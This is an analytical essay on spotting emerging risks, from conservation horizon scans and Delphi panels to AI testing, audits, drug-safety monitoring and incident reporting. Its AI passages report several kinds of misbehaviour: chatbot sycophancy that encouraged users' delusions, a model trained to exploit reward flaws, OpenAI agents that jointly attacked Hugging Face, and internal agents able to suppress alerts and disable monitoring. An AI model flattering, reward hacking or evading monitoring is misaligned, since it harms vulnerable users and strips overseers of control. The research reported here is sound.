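The business strategist Igor Ansoff popularized the term "weak signals" in a 1975 article, *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*. A weak signal is early, vague evidence that something important may be changing. Two years earlier, Arab oil producers had cut their exports, which surprised many large companies. Forecasts of such a move were publicly available, and according to Ansoff, some of the surprised managers had them on their desks.

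He blamed planning methods that could use only precise information. Managers who wait until they know exactly what a threat is and what it will cost may have no time left to respond. He suggested that they respond in stages. A manager with a vague sense of danger might ask someone to follow developments, and commit serious money only once the threat is concrete.

The note an OpenAI agent left for other agents in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, is easy to recognise now as a weak signal. At the time it was presumably one of many odd events, and most odd events mean nothing. Suppose a company receives 10,000 unusual reports a year, of which 10 matter. A filter that catches nine of those 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag just over 500 reports, and fewer than 2% of them will matter.

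Automated searches have run into this problem in biology. *Trouble on the horizon* (Hulme, 2024) reviews ways of anticipating invasive species and diseases. The European Food Safety Authority automatically searches over 12,000 sources in 72 languages for mentions of more than 1,000 plant pests, but full-time analysts still have to go through the results. The American programme PREDICT tried to build a global early-warning system for diseases that spread from animals to people, partly by searching the internet for reports of unusual events. Hulme says it failed to give early warning. It closed after a decade, a few months before Covid-19 appeared.

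### Scanning and forecasting

Horizon scanning is the search for questions that few people have asked, while forecasting starts with a definite question. Hulme suggests a prediction market on whether foot-and-mouth disease will establish itself in New Zealand's livestock by a given date. The price of the bet would give a probability, and after that date everyone could see who was right. But someone has to identify the disease as a possible threat before such a market can be set up.

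Horizon-scanning panels usually publish no probabilities, and the threats they name may take decades to arrive, which makes their performance much harder to judge. Hulme says the purpose of such work is to be better prepared, rather than to predict better. That aim is reasonable, but a panel can also use it as an easy excuse when nothing on its list happens.

### The Delphi method

Experts who meet in person tend to defer to whoever is most senior or speaks first. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers then show everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them, and the experts answer again. After a few rounds, the organisers take the average answer as the group's view.

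In an early experiment, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. At first the highest answer was 100 times the lowest, but by the end it was about twice the lowest. Nobody ever found out whether the final answers were accurate. Experts may converge because they have heard good reasons, or because they don't like disagreeing with the group.

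### How a conservation scan works

Conservation biologists have run a global horizon scan every year since 2009, using a modified Delphi method. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest. A panel of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers scored 96 issues, discussed the top 35 at a workshop and picked 15.

Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues (2014), in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, set out the procedure in more detail:

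1. Each panellist suggests at least two issues that are emerging, globally relevant and not widely known among conservationists. Panellists can consult other people, and at least 369 people contributed ideas in the 2014 scan.
2. Everyone reads a description of about 200 words and scores each issue from 1 to 1,000. A high score means that the issue is poorly known and likely to have substantial effects on the environment.
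3. The organisers convert each panellist's scores into a ranking and average the rankings, so a panellist who gives generous scores has no extra influence.
4. For each issue on the shortlist, two panellists who did not suggest it research the details and judge how likely it is to become prominent.
5. The panel discusses every shortlisted issue at a workshop. The person who suggested it can't be among the first three to speak.
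6. Panellists score the issues again in private, and the 15 with the best average rank make the final list.

Under this scoring rule, a well-known issue gets a low score however serious it is, as climate change as a whole would. The final list therefore contains neglected issues rather than the 15 greatest threats to nature. In 2026 it included small AI models that could transform wildlife monitoring, and mirror biomolecules, which are mirror-image versions of the molecules in living things.

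The scan also included changes in land use caused by appetite-suppressing drugs. A regulator assessing a weight-loss drug has little reason to consider how farmland use would change if millions of people ate less, so a scan can identify effects that the assessment might miss.

For *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, a panel of 14 professionals used a similar method with some extra safeguards. Seymour, Tolley and colleagues (2026) secretly assigned two "cynics" to criticise each shortlisted issue. They also gave panellists the first list in different random orders, so that tired readers would not all neglect the same issues.

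### The record of past scans

In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) traced how the 15 issues from the first scan had developed in the scientific literature and the news. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

This looks like a good result for issues that the panel chose partly because few people knew about them. But the team was reviewing its own scan, and publishing the list may have drawn attention to some of the issues. Judging the result also requires knowing how many of 15 obscure issues picked another way would have become important over the same decade.

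The review counts false alarms, the listed issues that came to nothing (three of 15), but not misses, the important issues that the panel failed to name. The panel named 11 new issues that became at least moderately important to conservation over the decade. That would be half of all such issues if there were 22 but a tenth if there were 110, and the review would count three false alarms in either case.

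Misses are probably the more serious error for a scan. As Sutherland and colleagues pointed out in 2014, an unlikely issue still deserves a place on the list if its effects could be substantial, so a panel with no false alarms would be too timid. They suggested that another way to judge scans would be to see whether the share of emerging issues that nobody identified goes down. Someone would have to list a decade's important new issues independently and then check how many the panels had named. (Two panels that worked separately could also estimate the number of missing issues by capture–recapture.)

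The rejected suggestions would be worth checking too. In 2026 the panel dropped 81 of its 96 issues. If one of those 81 becomes important, the panel found it but misjudged it when scoring. Better scoring might have kept that issue, but it would not have helped with one that nobody suggested.

Horizon scanners can correctly identify a threat but miss its important consequences. South Africa's 2020 scan, finished just before the Covid-19 pandemic, included diseases that spread from animals to people, which would have counted as a success in the ten-year review. But the panel had concentrated on how concern about such diseases might encourage conservation. Seymour and colleagues acknowledge that the panel never considered what a pandemic would do to conservation. It did not anticipate that lockdowns would stop ecotourism, which helps to pay for conservation, or that the country's tourism sector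 would lose more than 40% of its jobs. British planners had a similar experience because they had prepared for an influenza pandemic.

### Surveys and scenarios for AI

The largest comparable exercise for AI instead aimed to prioritize risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 categories of risk by probability and severity. They also judged who was most vulnerable and who was most responsible for dealing with the risks. The experts came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

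The experts gave 18 of the 24 categories more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if things carry on as they are. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least

$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$

The categories aren't independent, since one event could fall into several, so the ratings could imply a much lower figure. The study also counted any financial loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that.

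*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* took its 24 categories from MIT's AI Risk Repository before the study began. Its ranking of these already identified risks is useful for deciding where to spend money, but nobody could vote for a 25th category. The experts may have raised new risks in their comments or in response to an open question about which three risks concerned them most. However, the researchers chose excerpts to publish partly for whether they reflected a pattern across several experts, and grouped them under the same 24 risks, so a worry that only one expert had would probably not appear. The conservation panels do nearly the opposite by giving extra credit to issues that few people know about.

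The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has an expert group on AI futures. The OECD's *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives* (2024) identifies ten priority benefits and ten priority risks, including cyberattacks, disinformation and races between developers. People had already described most of the risks.

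Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has tried scenarios instead. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures:

| Scenario | AI progress | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Limited use of AI, few jobs lost, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Open-weight models nearly match the best private ones, and misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | An economic boom, with people still involved in most tasks |
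| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI replaces a large share of cognitive workers, and profits go mostly overseas |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work, and systems with hidden goals have significant control over critical systems |

For the first version of its AI scenarios, in 2023, GO-Science worked with more than 70 experts to choose five factors that were both important and very uncertain, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate. They gave each factor two extreme outcomes, which makes $2^5 = 32$ combinations. They removed all but 13 as implausible or incoherent, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. In the 2026 version, GO-Science added job losses as a sixth factor and scored each factor from 1 to 5. That allows $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, so five scenarios can only illustrate the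 range.

A government department can test a policy against each scenario to find weaknesses without knowing which future is coming. For instance, a retraining scheme for a few thousand junior office workers might be adequate in Slow Burn but far too small in Transformation Economy. Officials could then look for a version that they can expand quickly.

GO-Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios and says they are not predictions. This avoids false precision, but a department with a limited budget must still decide how much to spend on preparing for the Take-Off scenario. Without an official estimate, it will probably rely on an unofficial one that nobody has examined.

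Events can also happen in a different order than a scenario describes. In GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, misaligned AI systems can coordinate with each other, and the most powerful systems appear from 2029 onwards. Less than a month after GO-Science published its scenarios, agents in an OpenAI test jointly attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were far less capable than the systems in Take-Off, and GO-Science warns that the real future will combine elements of several scenarios. But an official who had treated coordination between agents as a problem for 2029 would have been unprepared.

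Britain also has a National Security Risk Assessment, which ranks threats by likelihood and impact. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years. These limits keep the list short enough to use, but a two-year horizon can miss important developments. In the GO-Science scenarios Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the decisive advances come in 2029, about three years after publication, so the assessment would have excluded them.

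The likelihood floor also excludes unknown unknowns, because they have no estimated likelihood. Even when officials have identified a hazard, they may have no evidence to tell whether it would happen once in 10,000 years or once in a million, so whether it appears in the assessment depends on their guess. Mengesha and colleagues think GO-Science's scenarios have the opposite weakness, because they describe possible worlds without specifying what the government would need to be able to do in them.

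### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues, who separate observed, imagined and unimagined catastrophes, would have insurers put numbers on the imagined ones. They call the process dark speculation, and it runs as a loop:

1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe that has not happened.
2. Underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost.
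3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for events that have actually happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a figure for the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figure, then starts on another story.

In one example scenario, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, where 5,000 passengers travel in the contaminated cars. A good scenario includes at least one point where somebody could have prevented the disaster, so that a government can see where it might intervene.

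The simplest version of their mathematics is the compound Poisson model, which insurers use for rare and expensive events. If $N(t)$ catastrophes happen in $t$ years and the $i$-th one causes a loss of $Z_i$, the total loss is

$X(t) = Z_1 + Z_2 + \dots + Z_{N(t)}$

The model assumes that catastrophes happen independently of each other, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year. If the average loss is $\xi$ and does not depend on how many catastrophes there are, the expected total is

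$E[X(t)] = \lambda t \xi$

Suppose underwriters expect a particular catastrophe once every 50 years, at an average cost of $5 billion. Then the annual rate $\lambda$ is 0.02 and the expected loss is $100 million a year. The chance of ten years without such a catastrophe is $e^{-0.2}$, or about 82%, so a quiet decade would be weak evidence for or against their estimate.

An analyst who considers only past events would leave this loss out. Carpenter and colleagues allow for some chance, $\pi$, that she thinks of it anyway. On average, her estimate of the yearly loss is then too low by

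$(1 - \pi)\lambda\xi$

If $\pi$ is 20%, she is $80 million a year short.

But this formula compares her estimate with the underwriters' estimate, not with the true risk, which nobody knows. If the underwriters have overestimated the likelihood tenfold, the true expected loss is $10 million a year, and her average estimate of $20 million is much closer than their $100 million. Carpenter and colleagues do consider overanxious estimates, and argue that keeping the underwriters separate from the authors would help, provided that the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. It is unclear whether real underwriters would do so.

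The proposal has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, with the wind blowing in a specified direction. Insurers estimate the property damage, business losses and injured workers' claims.

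This supports only half of the proposal, because the exercise involves estimating the attack's cost but not its likelihood. The cost is also easier to estimate than that of most AI catastrophes, since insurers know which buildings and workers they cover near that corner.

Dark speculation has been modeled mathematically but not yet tested as an institution. The paper proposing it says the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it. The paper also notes that the model treats attacks as independent, whereas real attacks often come in clusters, for example after someone discovers a new software flaw. Publishing the stories could help attackers, and a misaligned AI system might learn which harmful acts people had not thought of. Some stories might therefore have to stay secret, which would make them harder for others to check or improve.

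### Vivid stories, shared blind spots and unread reports

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely, even though each detail can only make it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in relations was. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although the first group's question covered a break in relations with or without an invasion.

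Carpenter and colleagues want stories rich in detail, but each uncertain step added to a story makes it less likely. If a catastrophe needs five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of only about 3%. Separate underwriters should be less attached to a story than the people who wrote it, but the detail could still lead them to overestimate its probability. They could reduce this error by estimating each step separately and multiplying the results.

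Recent fears can also dominate a whole set of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 scenarios in a US emergency planning set were about terrorism, which biased the resulting list of what the country needed. For their own AI scenarios, they chose three either-or features in advance, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This makes it harder for one fear to dominate the set, though the scenario writers still choose the features.

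Panels can also miss an issue because none of their experts know about it, and anonymous scoring, which protects experts from pressure to agree, can't prevent this. Hulme found that most of the emerging issues identified by scans in invasion science were already well known to researchers. He also notes that more than half of the alien species recorded since 1950 had no earlier record of establishing themselves in another region. Experts working from databases of known invaders would have had little chance of predicting them.

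A more varied panel would help, and Seymour and colleagues say their next one could include farmers, industry and people with indigenous and local knowledge. Their scan shows why people outside AI should look for its consequences. They warned that planners with little expertise might use chatbots to write environmental impact assessments, and that invented information could end up in decisions about land. A developer testing a general-purpose model would probably not have thought of this, but it was an obvious worry for people who read such assessments.

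Carpenter and colleagues argue that even a biased panel is better than none if it produces new scenarios. Such a panel probably does improve the list of scenarios, but a long list may also convince people that they have thought of everything. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that speculating could make people overconfident and lead them to underestimate what remains unknown.

A good scan can still fail if nobody with the power to act reads it. Hulme says futures work on invasive species has not involved decision-makers enough, and he lists slow follow-up as a weakness of scans for new species. In 2014, for example, a British panel ranked the quagga mussel as a leading threat to native wildlife, and the mussel turned up in a river near Heathrow Airport that autumn.

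Some findings reach people who can act on them. The conservation panel's 2012 scan included sterile farming, in which growers clear wildlife and plants from around their fields to keep food free of contamination. According to Sutherland and colleagues, the scan and later studies helped make American regulators aware of the environmental damage from this practice while they were developing new food-safety rules. The ten-year review also found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the 2009 issues and more involved in them, although some of this change would have happened without the scan.

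Officials can't act on all 15 issues every year, and only a third of those on the 2009 list became widely important. Ansoff's idea of responding in stages suits this record. For most issues, it would be enough to assign one person to follow developments and to agree in advance on what would justify spending more.

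## Finding unlisted hazards through testing, monitoring and incident reports

Tracking an emerging issue in AI eventually requires evidence from real models and the people who use them. Developers can gather this evidence before release by testing a model, and after release by monitoring use and collecting reports of harm. Evidence from either stage can reveal hazards that are missing from every scan and checklist.

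Sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong, are a good case for judging these methods. Most people find this merely annoying, but if someone is starting to believe that strangers are following him, the chatbot may encourage the belief at any hour.

### Warnings before 2025

Joseph Weizenbaum, who built ELIZA in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist, wrote in 1976 that even brief exposure to the program could bring on delusional thinking in normal people. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at the AI developer Anthropic found that language models tended to repeat users' opinions back to them, and that people sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a medical journal whether chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis.

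In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported on a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so the trial could not show that heavy use had made them lonely.

By April 2025, this was a known unknown for psychiatrists and AI researchers, but OpenAI did not test for it before releasing a model.

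### Named tests and open-ended tests

To test for a named hazard, testers have to define it and decide how to score it. For sycophancy, they might ask a factual question, claim to believe a different answer, and count how often the model switches to that answer. They can easily repeat the test on every new version and compare the results with a fixed limit, but they will learn little about anything else. In open-ended testing, people or other AI systems explore what a model does without a fixed target.

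OpenAI used both kinds of test on the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes automated tests of mathematics, coding and general chat, safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users, and a trial with a small number of ordinary users. Experts also talked to the model informally, in what the company calls "vibe checks". None of the tests that the update had to pass measured sycophancy. Only these experts raised doubts, and they were more worried about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy.

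The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One of them rewarded the model in training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial with users was unlikely to expose the problem because it also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and people who enjoy flattery would approve of it there too.

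OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite its testers' doubts. It has since promised to block a launch over such doubts if necessary, and to let some volunteers try certain models early. This is a sensible change, although testers will often feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. Managers could ask uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them and build a quick test from those. In April 2025, that might have taken a few days and identified the problem.

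### Automated audits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether auditors could find a problem in a model without being told what it was. They trained the model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers. They had invented 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and described them in the model's training data. The model learned to seek higher scores even when this made its answers worse for the user.

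Four teams then investigated the model, knowing only that it might have a worrying objective. The three teams that could examine its parameters and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. Four teams are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that outside auditors need access to more than a model's replies.

OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had agreed to give four outside evaluators such access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They would be able to see unfinished models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI said this would help them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". One of the four, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

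Later in 2025, Anthropic had AI agents investigate the model with the hidden objective. A single agent identified the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. If ten agents worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 75\%$

but somebody would still have to recognise which of the ten reports was right. Another agent, designed to search more broadly, found seven out of ten odd behaviours that researchers had planted in other models. Planted behaviours make it possible to score the auditors, though real problems may be subtler or have no single cause.

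Anthropic's researchers have also found behaviour that nobody planted. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, they let two copies of the model talk to each other with hardly any instructions. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the copies nearly always turned to the nature of consciousness, and often went on to thank each other profusely and discuss spiritual themes. The same thing happened within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations where an automated tester had given the model a specific task or role. Nobody had written a test for this behaviour, and a test that stopped after one answer would have missed it.

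In mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic used an automated auditor that played various users. Several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, sometimes encouraged a simulated user's delusions. They tended to object at first and suggest getting help, then became more supportive of the delusions after a few turns. Newspapers had already reported on real people with such delusions, so the researchers had good reason to test for them. An automated auditor can try far more conversations than a person can, but it still depends heavily on the situations that people suggest.

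### What developers promise about unlisted risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would manage catastrophic risks. It named four categories to track: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI conceded that this list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns".

As part of the search, OpenAI held a public competition, offering $25,000 in credits for its models to each of up to ten people with the best ideas about less obvious ways to cause a catastrophe with AI. The competition was about deliberate misuse, so it was unlikely to produce a warning about an unintended problem such as chatbots agreeing with users too much. Aleksander Madry, who led this work, argued in the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* that people sitting in a room would never think of some of these risks,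 and that the company would learn about them only when the public used its models.

On 15 April 2025, ten days before the flattering update reached all users, the company published a second version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains no separate process for unknown unknowns. The company instead uses a "holistic risk assessment" to choose which capabilities to track, and reviews the framework at least once a year. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

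1. Someone can identify a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Someone can measure the capability with a test.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm would not be possible, at that scale or cost, without frontier AI.
5. The harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

The first two criteria exclude any hazard nobody has identified yet. The fifth fits poorly with harm that develops over months of conversation. Five further "research categories" cover capabilities that don't meet all the criteria, such as resisting shutdown, but somebody has to name those too. The framework applies to minor updates only if they make a model unexpectedly more capable, and a change in personality may not do that.

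OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address that risk through other policies. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. The removal probably made little difference to the April update, because the old category covered a model's ability to change people's minds, which a sycophantic model doesn't do.

The 2023 promise suited unlisted hazards better, but it was hard to enforce. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that searched and found nothing from one that hardly searched, unless the company publishes its methods and some of the ideas it rejected. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is changing the framework again and that new monitoring, which widens the search, has added a computing overhead of about 20%.

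### How the EU Code identifies further risks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published to meet European and Californian requirements focuses on the same four. Regulation thus led OpenAI to cover influence over people's beliefs again, after the company had dropped it from its own framework.

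The Code also sets out a process for finding risks beyond those four:

1. The company lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to consider evidence from similar models, past incidents and near misses.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk.
3. It decides which of them are systemic, meaning roughly that they could cause large-scale harm.

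The Code gives public mental health as an example of what might go on the first list, and asks companies to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company must repeat the whole risk-management process before a major decision such as a release or a significant update. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that the company should use what it learns from monitoring after release in its analysis.

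This procedure handles unlisted hazards better than OpenAI's five criteria because the company has to start with broad kinds of harm, whether or not anyone has a test for them. Its main weakness is that the company decides which risks are systemic. A company might list sycophancy in the first step and drop it in the third, arguing that each case affects only one person.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models, not to the products built on them, although its signatories accept that they should consider the surrounding software "as reasonably foreseeable". Sycophancy depends partly on that software. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, so testing the model without memory might have underestimated the problem.

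### Thalidomide and drug-safety monitoring

Medicine has a longer history of looking for harms that tests missed. In 1957 the West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a safe sedative, and doctors in many countries later prescribed it for morning sickness. The company had not tested whether the drug harmed unborn children. More than 10,000 babies were born with serious defects, often with very short arms or legs.

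Doctors had already noticed that thalidomide could damage nerves in adults. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing the drug for the US Food and Drug Administration, read one of their reports in early 1961 and asked the manufacturer for more evidence. Her request delayed approval long enough to keep thalidomide off the American market, which also protected people from the birth defects she did not yet know it caused.

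In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, linked limb defects in newborns to the drug thalidomide. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, independently reported the same suspicion. Grünenthal withdrew the drug that month, four years after launching it. The defects were so rare that a few dozen cases in one city stood out. The link would have been much harder to find if the drug had caused a common problem, such as miscarriage.

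Governments then set up spontaneous reporting systems, in which doctors file a report whenever they suspect that a drug has harmed a patient. Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, and the World Health Organization began to pool reports from ten countries in 1968. Doctors can report a suspected effect even if nobody has linked it to the drug before.

Regulators soon had too many reports to read each one for patterns. One way to search them is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares how often an effect appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all the others:

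$\text{PRR} = \dfrac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$

Here $a$ is the number of reports that link the drug to the effect, and $b$ is the number of other reports about that drug. The letters $c$ and $d$ are the same two counts for all other drugs. Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis described the method in 2001 with British data on rifabutin, an antibiotic. Of 55 reports about rifabutin, 41 mentioned uveitis, an inflammation of the eye. Only 754 of 592,712 reports about other drugs did so. The ratio was

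$\dfrac{41/55}{754/592{,}712} \approx 586$

They suggested investigating any pair of drug and effect with at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For 15 newly marketed drugs, this rule flagged 481 pairs. About 70% were side effects that doctors already recognised, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation. That is a manageable number of leads, and the known side effects among them suggest that the method detects real side effects.

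The ratio does not show how common a side effect is, because regulators can't tell from the reports how many people took the drug without trouble. Doctors also fail to report most side effects. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% went unreported. Regulators can still use the ratio if doctors underreport all effects about equally, but publicity about one effect can make doctors report it more often and raise its ratio.

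Analysts could not apply the method to chatbots unchanged. Suppose 5% of the reports about one chatbot mention delusions, compared with 1.25% of those about its competitors. The ratio is 4, which would justify an investigation. If the competitors then train their chatbots the same way and their figure also rises to 5%, the ratio falls to 1, and the warning disappears because the harm has spread. Analysts would also have to compare chatbots with other software or with their own earlier versions.

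### Databases of AI incidents

AI has no equivalent of the Yellow Card scheme that receives a comparable number of reports. The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020 and holds more than 1,000 incidents, which volunteers and editors collect mainly from press articles. The OECD's monitor, launched in 2023, uses software to find and classify news stories about harm from AI. Both let developers and regulators see what has gone wrong elsewhere.

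Both also depend on what journalists choose to report. Journalists are more likely to write about a death than about a man who quietly stopped taking his medicine, and more likely to name ChatGPT than an obscure app. If twice as many people use chatbots and journalists become twice as likely to report each case of harm, the number of recorded incidents will quadruple even though the chatbots are no more dangerous per user. Coverage of one lawsuit can also prompt similar complaints, which breaks the Good–Turing assumption that reports are independent.

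In April 2025, the press quickly exposed at least the most obvious form of the problem with ChatGPT. Users posted examples of the chatbot's absurd praise, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it was even supporting "outright delusions". OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It had enough evidence by Sunday to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

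The more serious harm took longer to come to light. In May and June, American magazines and newspapers described people who, after long conversations with ChatGPT, believed they had a divine mission or lived in a simulation. In August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI and quoted extensively from his chats in their complaint. He had died two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing the flattering update. That update therefore cannot explain his death, whatever part the chatbot played, and withdrawing it could not have solved the whole problem.

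Families' complaints have become an important source of information because they can include whole conversations that outsiders would otherwise never see. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits over suicides, mental-health crises and violence. In October 2026, eight US states also sued, alleging among other things that the chatbot's agreeable design reinforces dangerous beliefs. The courts have not yet established whether these allegations are true. Lawsuits are a slow and expensive way to find a hazard, and they usually require an injury that someone already blames on the product.

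### What developers can see in their own data

Developers know how many people use their products, so they can estimate how common a problem is, which incident databases alone don't allow. They can also search conversations for unfamiliar patterns. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that groups conversations by topic and shows staff summaries instead of the users' own words. Clio helped staff find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, whose conversations looked harmless individually.

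A use that accounts for a small percentage of messages can still involve many people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, which is nearly 50 million a day out of roughly 2.5 billion. OpenAI had admitted in May 2025 that deeply personal use was much less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus of its work. A company that classified messages only by the uses it expected might have put these under "other" for some time.

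OpenAI published its first estimates of mental-health emergencies among its users on 27 October 2025. Raicu reports that the company found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The Australian Psychological Society calculates that 0.07% is about 560,000 people, given more than 800 million weekly users. An estimated 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

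These numbers measure how many people might need help, not how many the chatbot has harmed. Roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so a random group of 800 million would include more than two million people with that illness alone. Some of the 560,000 would have been unwell without ChatGPT, and some may have found it helpful.

Comparing users before and during the April update would reveal more, though only OpenAI has the data to do it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of weekly users then at 500 million. Suppose the share with possible signs of psychosis or mania had risen from 0.07% to 0.08% during the update. That would be 50,000 more people. Even samples of a million users from each period would show about 700 cases before the update and 800 during it, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. An increase might still mean that unwell people were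 talking to the chatbot more, not that more people were becoming unwell, but it would be much better evidence than a single percentage.

Monitoring can also fail when an AI agent has access to a company's own systems. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts that in October 2026 OpenAI reported finding internal agents that could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A lack of alerts is poor evidence of safety if the monitored agents can suppress them.

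### When tests and rules followed

OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Tests for other mental-health problems took longer to add. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental-health experts, which the company says reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%, based on its own measurements. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that future safety tests will cover these conversations, including those in which users become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

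New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, 27 months after Østergaard's warning, and a Californian law followed in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. More general reporting duties have developed separately:

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, since August 2025 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, including deaths and serious harm to health | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 10 for a death |
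| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, with definitions largely similar to California's | 72 hours |
| California's companion chatbot law, from July 2027 | How often the company referred users to a crisis service, and what procedures it has | Once a year |

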